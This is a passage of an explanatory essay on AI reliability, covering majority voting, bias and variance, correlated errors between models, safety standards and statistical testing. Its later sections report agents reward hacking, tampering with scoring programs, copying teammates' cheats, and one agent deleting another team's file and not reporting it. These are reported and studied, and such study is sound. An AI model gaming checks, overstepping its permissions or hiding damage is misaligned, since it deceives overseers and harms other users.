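### Voting on a single claim

Suppose every claim ends in a decision to pay or refuse, and each run gets the decision wrong with probability *p*, whatever happens in the other runs. A vote of three goes wrong if exactly two runs are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are. The probability of this is

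3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

With *p* = 0.05 this comes to 0.00725, or about 7 wrong claims in 1,000 instead of 50. A vote of five goes wrong only if at least three runs do, which has probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

With five runs, the error rate is about 0.00116, or about 1 wrong claim in 1,000. The benefit of extra runs shrinks quickly. Going from one run to three takes 2,000 extra runs per 1,000 claims and prevents about 43 errors, while going from three to five takes another 2,000 runs and prevents only about 6 more.

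Voting does nothing for systems B and C. Each makes the same decision in every run, so its 50 wrong decisions win unanimously.

Voting can even do harm when errors vary from run to run. Suppose another system is always right on 940 of the claims but wrong five times out of six on the other 60. It also gets 50 claims wrong in an average run. But on those 60 claims the wrong decision is the usual one, so adding more votes makes it more likely to win.

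| Runs per claim | Wrong claims, system A | Wrong claims, systems B and C | Wrong claims, errors five times in six on 60 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 7 | 50 | 56 |
| 5 | 1 | 50 | 58 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 50 | 59 |

So the arithmetic for system A holds only if the runs err independently of each other and the error rate on each claim is below one half. An average error rate of 5% does not guarantee either condition.

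The insurer can learn a good deal about which kind of system it has by running the same claims twice, even if it does not know the right decisions. Two runs of A would disagree on about 95 claims in 1,000, two runs of the system in the last column on about 17, and two runs of B or C on none.

### How well voting works on language models

Language model users often ask the same question several times and keep the most common answer, a technique called self-consistency. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that as the number of runs grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. The vote's accuracy therefore cannot exceed the share of questions on which that answer is right.

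In one set of records, a small model from 2024 got 77% of grade-school maths problems right on a single run. Voting across repeated runs raised this to 87%, where it levelled off, even though the model had produced the right answer at least once for almost every problem. On harder problems, an even smaller model improved from about 27% to 45% after about 64 runs and then hardly improved further.

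Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions on the harder problems and found that the model's success rate on any given problem barely changed between them. The runs were close to independent, but repetition helped little on many problems because the model's most common answer was wrong. Bahuguna's *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered two small models' accuracy on most of the problems in a hard science test.

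When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several others. In the records of the harder maths problems, the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but voting got 45% right.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) offers a closer comparison with system A. Four of the models in the study write out their reasoning before they answer, and got about 95% of 500 maths problems right on a single run. Voting over eight runs removed about a quarter of their errors, whereas the same vote would remove more than 99% of A's. Most of the models' errors on this test were too consistent for voting to correct, though these were openly available models of modest size, and larger ones may behave differently.

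### Splitting error into bias and variance

Statisticians have a standard way to measure how much of a system's error is random. Suppose a repair costs 1,000, and one system always estimates it at 900 while another says 900 or 1,100 with equal probability. Both are off by 100 every time, so both have a mean squared error of 10,000. The first system's error is all *bias*, the gap between its average output and the truth. The second system's average is exactly right, so its error is all *variance*, the spread of its outputs around their average. In general,

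error = bias² + variance

Averaging many runs would correct the second system but not the first.

The same split works for decisions if a right one scores 0 and a wrong one scores 1. System A's average score on each claim is 0.05, so its squared bias is 0.05², or 0.0025. Its variance is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. These add up to its error of 0.05, of which 95% is variance. On the 50 claims that B and C get wrong, they score 1 every time, so all of their error is bias.

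Averaging over *E* runs divides the variance by *E* but doesn't change the bias, so an average of many runs of system A would still be only 95% in favour of the right decision. Voting does better because it turns that 95% majority into a definite answer. For the system that errs five times in six on certain claims, voting over many runs makes the wrong answer to those claims almost certain.

### *The Hot Mess of AI*

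In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split to study how language models fail. Working through a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, they asked whether more capable AI would fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess", behaving in ways that serve no goal. Their main measure, *error-incoherence*, is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. System A would score 0.95, and B and C would both score 0. Like the consistency measure of Rabanser and colleagues, error-incoherence does not distinguish errors that people can predict from errors they cannot.

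They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all current in mid-2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about the models' attitudes to things such as being shut down. They also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve.

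Separating bias from variance takes repeated runs, so the study collected at least 30 samples per question. For the multiple-choice tests, each question was run three times with each of ten different sets of example questions placed before it. Randomness here therefore covers more than it does for system A. If one set of examples reliably causes a model to answer wrongly, the error counts as variance, even though it would recur whenever those examples were used.

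Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to get longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer runs. Allowing more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, but this effect was weaker.

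The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent than smaller models' on easy MMLU questions, but at least as incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend there was noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as models grew, so the larger models' remaining errors were more incoherent.

The researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change. Theory predicts this result, so the test is mainly useful for confirming that repeated runs of a real model behave like independent draws.

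### Objections to the hot-mess reading

The most detailed criticism is RobertM's post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. RobertM first objects to the word "incoherence", because the paper measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the amount. A nearly perfect model whose few errors were all variance would score as extremely incoherent, and a broken model that always gave the same answer would score as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that the paper emphasises cases where larger models were more incoherent, although incoherence fell or stayed level with size in most experiments, and that none of this supports conclusions about superintelligent AI.

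In replies under the post, the paper's team agreed that the word had confused readers and that their blog post had overstated some implications. They maintained that the finding about length was extremely robust. On size, one reply pointed out that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three settings in the paper's summary figure. One of these is the imitation task, with models of at most 5 million parameters, and the other is a small survey of people's impressions of how intelligent and coherent various entities are. Neither is strong evidence of how errors change in large language models, so the critic has the stronger argument on this point. In their revised summary, the team call the relationship "inconsistent".

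*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding that answers vary more when models reason for longer. On many questions, a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. Any model's answers would then vary more on longer runs because of the questions. If so, the results do not show that long reasoning makes models erratic, and forcing a model to reason briefly might not help.

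Whatever causes the correlation, it can help someone decide when to repeat a run, because unusually long reasoning suggests that another run may give a different answer. But even when variance makes up a large share of the error, voting is not guaranteed to find the right answer. For example, a model that guesses evenly among four options has high variance, yet a vote over its guesses is right only a quarter of the time.

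Althoubi's results seem to point the other way. The study tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off and nothing else changed. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. For the larger model on the 500 maths problems, the probability rose from 30% to 49%. The findings are compatible, because switching reasoning on is a different change from reasoning more than usual. Althoubi cites earlier work in which forcing a model to continue past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and reduced the number of problems where most answers were wrong by a factor of about 2.7 on average. But the remaining errors agreed with each other more and were harder to outvote.

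### Small errors over many steps

Repetition matters more when a task has many steps and fails if any of them fails. With a 95% chance of success at each of 20 steps, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Taking the majority of three runs at every step raises this to 86%, and a majority of five raises it to 98%.

Voting only at the end would be much less effective, because each complete run would still succeed only 36% of the time. If the failed runs all reached the same wrong result, a majority vote of three runs would be right 29% of the time, which is worse than a single run.

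These figures assume that every step is equally risky and that errors are independent. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a similar assumption fitted data on AI agents well. The data came from METR, which measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before an agent's success rate drops to 50%. If the risk of failure is the same for every minute of work, the success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. An agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks lasting about 20 minutes.

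Ord later concluded that the risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length cannot show whether this is true, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the chance of success per step is 100% on half of all tasks and 90% on the rest. The average is 95%, but 56% of 20-step tasks succeed, compared with 36% if the chance were 95% on every task. The hard tasks tend to fail early, so the risk seems to fall over time even though it is constant within each task. METR's repeated runs suggest that differences in difficulty are large. Zhao cites figures showing that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

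The number of steps can also change the error rate at each step. In four experiments on two open models, Zhao asked for either a shorter or a longer series of steps and compared accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. Accuracy on these steps was lower in the longer version every time. Multiplying a model's accuracies on isolated steps may therefore overestimate its accuracy on a long task.

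### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed how much voting can achieve in favourable conditions. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly.

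For each move, MAKER repeatedly asked a small, inexpensive model, gpt-4.1-mini, until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is wrong with probability *p*, and all wrong votes go to the same rival answer, the wrong answer wins with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

With one error per 1,000 votes, a lead of two would leave about one wrong move in a million, so the full solution would probably contain an error. A lead of three, which MAKER used, leaves about one in a billion. A lead of six would be enough even with system A's error rate of 5%. Voting can work on such long tasks because the lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

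The steps had to be very small for this to work. Each request covered a single move and included the position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle. The model only had to carry out a plan that people had given it.

A simple program could also check the form of the answers. MAKER discarded any response that was too long or wrongly formatted and sampled another, because these faults were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. When MAKER accepted such responses, the first two votes on a move were both wrong much more often. The program could not check whether a well-formed move was correct, so MAKER still needed the vote.

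Finally, the errors had to be nearly independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it got no move wrong both times, whereas systematic errors would have recurred. But one move in the full solution took 18 votes to decide, for no apparent reason, and a sample of 10,000 moves had only about a 1% chance of including it. A test can therefore show that most errors are random but miss a single step where the model errs systematically.

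Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which the player swaps two rows of pieces by sliding and jumping them, has more such steps. With 12 pieces on each side, it takes only 168 moves. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the winning strategy and had them vote on one move at a time, much as MAKER does. OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded in 76% of attempts with 11 pieces on each side but only 16% with 12. It was nearly always right on most moves, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones, where extra votes only confirmed the error.

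Pushkin and Abbé got further by having the model plan several moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, so that a bad move could be detected from the problems it caused later. With 13 pieces on each side, o4-mini then succeeded in 76% of attempts. Planning ahead helped because it gave the model a different view of the problem after repeating the same question had stopped working.

### Actions that cannot be undone

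All of these methods assume that no answer is acted on until the vote is over. An insurer can ask a system five times whether to pay a claim, but if each run could send the money, the customer might receive up to five payments.

Repeating an action can also make an accident more likely. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of deleting the wrong records each time it does a job. If it does the job three times on the live database, there is a 14% chance that at least one attempt deletes them. Choosing the best of the three results afterwards does not bring the records back. A check that the job was finished might also miss the damage. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that some runs counted as successful had taken irreversible, destructive actions.

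The obvious precaution is to vote on a proposed action before anyone carries it out, as MAKER did with every move. Another is to let the agent work on a copy of the database. Both are sensible where possible, but an agent often has to act to find out what to do next. Once it has emailed a customer, it cannot go back and try a different message. Hägele and colleagues likewise consider averaging impractical for agents acting in the world, because people usually cannot reset the world between attempts.

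Safeguards for an irreversible step therefore have to come before it is taken. Voting on the proposal will remove most random errors, but everything that follows will build on any error that survives the vote. It may be worth requiring a larger voting margin, or a person's approval, for the few actions that nobody can reverse.

### Relying on a known error rate

Because system A's error rate is known, the insurer can budget for its errors. If the rate stays at 5%, only about one in 400 batches of 1,000 claims will have more than 70 errors. An insurer that sets aside money for 70 errors per batch, and limits what each can cost, has a dependable bound on its losses.

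The insurer can also use the error rate to decide which claims to check. Suppose again that a clerk can decide any claim correctly at a cost of 0.2. The expected loss from relying on a single run of A is 0.05 times the cost of a wrong decision, so the clerk is worth using only if a wrong decision would cost more than 4. After a vote of three, the threshold rises to about 28. The insurer can rely on the system for claims below the threshold and send the rest to the clerk, without having to predict which decisions will be wrong.

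In this sense, A's failure mode is characterisable. Errors can occur on any claim, their frequency is 5%, and the insurer can work out what a wrong decision costs. This is enough for an insurer that spreads its losses over thousands of claims. It is less comforting to a customer with one claim, who faces a 5% risk of a wrong decision and cannot average it out.

The insurer also needs evidence that the errors are random, because running 1,000 claims once each would show the same 5% error rate for system C, whose errors might all fall on the same group of customers.

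## If errors are systematic, can they be found and designed around?

Someone who knows the conditions that cause a systematic error can remove it, avoid it or correct for it. If nobody knows them, repeating the decision does not help, because every copy of the system makes the same error. For example, a customer who asks an insurer's second office to reconsider a wrong decision will get the same answer if both offices use the same software.

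A known error can be very easy to correct. If an insurer's system always prices repairs 10% too low, the insurer can divide each estimate by 0.9. No such formula can correct estimates that scatter around the right price.

### Sending the difficult cases elsewhere

Sending system B's 50 handwritten claims, 5% of its total, to a clerk prevents all of its errors. A clerk who read a random 5% of system C's claims would catch only two or three of C's 50 errors.

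A person or a program has to sort the claims first. Suppose a program does this, but misses one handwritten claim in ten and wrongly flags 2% of the typed ones. The clerk then receives 45 handwritten claims and 19 typed ones, and 5 errors get through. At the earlier prices of 0.2 per claim the clerk reads and 1 per wrong decision, the insurer pays 17.8, compared with 10 for perfect sorting and 50 for doing nothing.

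Rough knowledge of the conditions can also be enough. At these prices, sending a group of claims to the clerk saves money whenever the system would get more than 20% of them wrong. If the insurer learned only that all of C's errors came from one region with 200 claims, it could send the whole region to the clerk for 40 and avoid a loss of 50. If the region had 300 claims, the clerk would cost 60, so accepting the errors would be cheaper.

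The insurer could instead retrain B to read handwriting, but that could change how B handles typed claims, which the insurer has already tested. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that people who change a model, prompt, tool or workflow should retest whatever the change affects, because evidence about the old configuration may no longer be valid. Sending handwritten claims to a clerk doesn't change B, so the evidence about typed claims still holds.

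### How safety engineers treat systematic failures

IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, separates random hardware failures from systematic failures. The random ones happen at unpredictable times as parts degrade, for example when a relay corrodes. Engineers estimate how often they will happen and add backup parts until the calculated rate is low enough. At the strictest of the standard's four levels, a safety function that runs continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

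A systematic failure follows from a definite cause, such as a design mistake, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures will eliminate it. Software failures are all of this kind, because programs do not wear out. Engineers do not normally calculate a rate for them under the standard. They follow prescribed methods of design, review and testing, which become more demanding at higher levels. (Even system A's errors would be systematic in this sense, since no part of the hardware has degraded.)

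Backups offer little protection against a design mistake they share with the main system. The Ariane 5 rocket carried a backup guidance computer, but it ran the same software as the main one, and both shut down for the same reason within a fraction of a second of each other.

A system can also be dangerous when nothing in it is broken. A car's camera may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, deals with such cases by sorting scenarios into four groups, according to whether developers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. The insurance systems can illustrate all four.

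| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Typed claims, for system B | Handwritten claims, for system B |
| Unknown | Kinds of claim that nobody has tested but the system would get right | The 50 claims that system C gets wrong |

Developers shrink the known unsafe group by improving the vehicle's design or restricting its use, and the unknown unsafe group by searching for new scenarios, which become known once found. The standard requires only that the remaining risk be acceptable. It therefore allows people to rely on a vehicle with some failure modes that nobody has described, provided there is good evidence that these rarely cause harm.

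Restricting a system's use means stating the conditions in which it is meant to work, called its operating domain. A driverless taxi company such as Waymo can choose which streets and weather its cars drive in. Pan and colleagues hold that a claim about an AI system's reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a stated operating domain and documented evidence. Their domain covers the intended users, the kinds of input, the tools the system depends on, and how much people expect conditions to drift or attackers to interfere.

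They also adapt failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list how a design can fail, what would cause each failure, how anyone would notice it and what would prevent or limit the harm. This analysis needs more than a list of parts, because an action can be wrong even when no single component seems to have failed. In Pan and colleagues' example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

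An operating domain is useful only if someone can tell when a case falls outside it. Some conditions, such as a handwritten date, are easy to recognise, but developers can exclude only the conditions they have thought of.

### Hidden conditions in two medical systems

In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks predicted best. Another model consisted of rules that people could read, one of which classed patients with a history of asthma as lower risk than other pneumonia patients.

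The pattern in the data was real. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that asthmatics with pneumonia got care quickly and were treated aggressively, which made them less likely to die. A hospital that sent them home as "low risk" would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern and considered the network too risky to use on patients.

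Checking the network's predictions against past records would not have found the problem, because asthmatic patients in those records usually did survive, as predicted. The predictions would become dangerous only when a hospital acted on them. The researchers found the problem because one model was readable and they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Caruana (2017), who worked on the project, asked what other "bad patterns" the neural network might contain that the rules had not revealed.

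In the second case, the errors were already in the test results. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The conditions the model was trained to detect included collapsed lung, which doctors commonly treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain.

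The researchers then labelled which test images showed a drain. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on collapsed lungs with drains and 0.77 on those without.

Drains were visible in 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set, so these cases dominated the overall score. But a patient with a drain is already being treated, and an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. The model therefore did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. The overall score would have badly misled anyone weighing errors by severity.

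### Searching for groups of errors

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups. The first is for experts to list the important subgroups beforehand and label the test data accordingly. This revealed that a model that detected 98% of hip fractures overall detected only 90% of subtle ones. However, the experts may leave a subgroup out. The second is to look through the errors for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the drains, but the reviewer may miss it, especially if it is rare.

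The third way is to have software search for groups, a technique now called slice discovery. Before an image model gives an answer, it converts the image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images that the model treats as similar get similar embeddings. A clustering program can group the test images by their embeddings, and researchers then look for groups with unusually high error rates. Finally, a person examines a high-error group and tries to say what its images have in common.

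When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on the collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster. A radiologist comparing the clusters would have had a good chance of noticing the difference. The method did much worse on X-rays of bones and joints, where metal implants, one of the known subgroups, appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

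A search can also find groups that have high error rates only by chance. Suppose an insurer looks at 100 groups of 20 claims decided by system A, whose errors have no pattern. Each group has about a 1.6% chance of containing four or more errors, so the insurer should expect to find one or two groups with at least four times the average error rate. The insurer has to test any such group on new claims before paying a clerk to handle it.

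The embedding may also leave out whatever causes the errors. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training makes networks ignore variation that is irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as slight differences in how a machine takes an image. If such a difference still causes errors, the affected images may not cluster together. Hospital records may not help either, because they seldom include such details.

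Developers who know which groups a model handles badly can train it to do better on them. One standard method, GroupDRO, improves performance on whichever group the model currently handles worst. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that such methods generally assume that someone already knows the groups or can approximate them.

### Conditions that lead AI agents to cheat

Researchers now look for similar conditions in language-model agents. One failure they study is *reward hacking*, in which an agent satisfies the check on its work without properly doing the task. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might rewrite it to recognise the test cases and print the expected answers.

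A first step is to read records of what agents did. Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, searched transcripts of past tests for cheating with a software tool, and people confirmed each case the researchers reported. One category was "solution contamination", where an agent solves a task using information it would not have in a realistic setting. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model as a monitor and checks it against examples of cheating that people have already identified. It treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Those may well be the cases least like the examples.

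Experiments can show which conditions make cheating more likely. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

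Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it, as 34% cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected. The effect also carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

These results suggest that a company could reduce cheating by deleting rejected cheats from the shared record instead of just labelling them, and by starting new jobs with agents that have not seen them. It would not need to understand why agents copy each other. But exposure to cheating does not determine whether a particular agent will cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

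### Errors that separately built systems share

If copies of a system all make the same errors, an obvious remedy is to use a system that somebody else built. Software engineers tried this long before language models. They had several teams write programs to the same specification and put the programs' outputs to a vote, hoping that different teams would make different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on one million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But at least two versions failed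 together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

Programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose θ is the chance that a newly written program will fail on a particular input. The chance that two separately written programs both fail is then the average of θ² over all inputs, which equals

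(average of θ)² + variance of θ

If every input is equally hard, the programs fail together only by coincidence. If some inputs are harder than others, they fail together more often. Suppose two claims systems each have a 50% chance of error, independently, on the same 100 difficult claims and are always right on the other 900. Each gets about 50 of the 1,000 claims wrong, and both are wrong on about 25. If every claim carried a 5% risk instead, both would be wrong on only two or three.

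Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the same effect in language models. They compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on a Helm question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

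Models from the same company agreed more, but only by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face after adjusting for other factors. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Some of this agreement may be harmless. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so unrelated test-takers would also pick the same ones more often than chance would predict. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that know the right answer will appear to make the same error. Such questions make up a larger share of a good model's apparent errors, which could explain part of the trend among more accurate models.

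Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two claims systems that are each 95% accurate and err independently would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of pay-or-refuse decisions. The two systems with 100 difficult claims in common agree on 95%, which is 4.5 points above that level out of a possible 9.5, so their score is 0.045/0.095, or about 0.47. The score is 0 for independent systems and 1 for identical ones. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers' full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

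Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably does not explain the trend. The models all date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may differ.

Shared errors can affect people as well as test scores. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would have got none. Every firm was hiring for the same job, and some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuited to it, so error doesn't explain the whole gap. But an applicant whom the models wrongly rank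 low gains little by applying elsewhere.

### When one model checks another

An insurer might use a second model to check the first, accept any decision they agree on, and send the rest to the clerk. How well this works depends on how many errors the models share. The table assumes that each gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong and ignores the cost of running the second model.

| Errors the two models share | Disagreements sent to the clerk | Wrong decisions accepted | Total cost |
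|---|---|---|---|
| Only those expected by chance | 95 | 2.5 | 21.5 |
| Half | 50 | 25 | 35 |
| All | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The checker is least useful when it raises the fewest objections, so an insurer that took a low rate of disagreement as a sign of accuracy would be most confident in the arrangement where the checker helps least.

A similar effect appears when one language model grades another without an answer key. Kim and colleagues found that each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. It underestimated stronger models, because it could not recognise right answers to questions it got wrong.

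Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 others' answers to 8,707 questions. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges, but the relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, but on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The study cannot prove that similarity caused the higher scores, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

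Choosing a checker from another company avoids the most obvious problem, but the small differences between companies on the leaderboards suggest that this won't be enough by itself. Before relying on a checker, the insurer should have people decide a sample of the claims on which the two models agree, because shared errors can go unnoticed only in those claims.

### Cheating that people can count but not foresee

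The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the other end of the range, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

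In the main, familiar forms of this failure mode, agents tamper with the program that scores them, reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or cross a boundary they should respect. In Faisal's example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

Even so, someone who knows how often an agent cheats may have little idea when it will cheat. An agent that always cheated in 16 of the 25 scenarios and never in the other nine would score 64%, and so would one that cheated 64% of the time in every scenario. A company could give the first agent only the kinds of work it does honestly, but could not safely use the second anywhere. Gray Swan also publishes results for each environment, which help to distinguish these cases. They do not show what the agent will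 do on a job unlike any of the scenarios.

The rates are also uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, for which Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Vaid's experiments suggest that a rate measured on agents working alone could be far too low for a team of agents that can see each other's cheats. A company therefore can't assume that a model with a measured rate of 0.8% will cheat in eight of every 1,000 jobs. Such a rate is better evidence for choosing between models than for predicting what one will do at work.

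A company can still design around kinds of cheating it knows about. It can keep the scoring program where the agent cannot alter it, and withhold permission to delete other teams' files, without knowing on which jobs the agent would try these things. But the company has to think of each kind of cheating beforehand. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) offers a way to study cheating that nobody anticipated. The benchmark plants loopholes in computer tasks so that software can detect when an agent exploits one. Researchers can then vary how much they tell an agent about the loopholes and test whether their instructions also prevent "unknown unknown" exploits that the instructions don't cover.

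## What can testing establish about failures nobody has anticipated?

Testing can count failures of every kind, including those that nobody anticipated and so nobody could design around. If an insurer draws 300 past claims at random and a system decides all of them correctly, the insurer has learned something about the system's overall failure rate. Reliabilists need this sort of evidence too, because a good record supports trust only if a bad system would have been unlikely to produce it. How far such evidence can replace a description of the failures depends mostly on how rare the failures have to be.

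### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. The probability that it gets through *n* trials without failing is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* were 5%, the chance of 300 correct decisions in a row would be about one in five million, so the insurer can safely rule out an error rate that high. To find the highest rate it cannot rule out, it looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

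(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 300 claims, the bound is 1%. "Confidence" here means that if the true rate were above the bound, a test with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

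The rule works for system C as well as for system A, because it only requires the draws to be independent. A claim drawn at random has a 5% chance of being one that C gets wrong, so a sample of 300 would almost certainly include at least one such claim. Running a single claim 300 times would not test the others.

Testing also requires someone who knows the right answers. At the earlier price of 0.2 per claim, a clerk can check 300 claims for 60. To show that the system errs on fewer than one claim in a million, the insurer would need 3 million correct decisions, and checking them would cost as much as 600,000 wrong ones. Even then, it would have a bound on how often the system fails but not on how severe the failures are. To bound its expected losses, it must multiply the failure rate bound by the largest loss one decision could cause, which it may know only because it has capped payments.

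### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems have to fail far less often than this. The requirement most often quoted for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year lifetime would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

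The table applies the rule of three to this requirement and some easier ones, assuming a single copy of the system runs continuously without failing.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 100 million hours (the strictest level of IEC 61508) | 300 million | 34,000 years |
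| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

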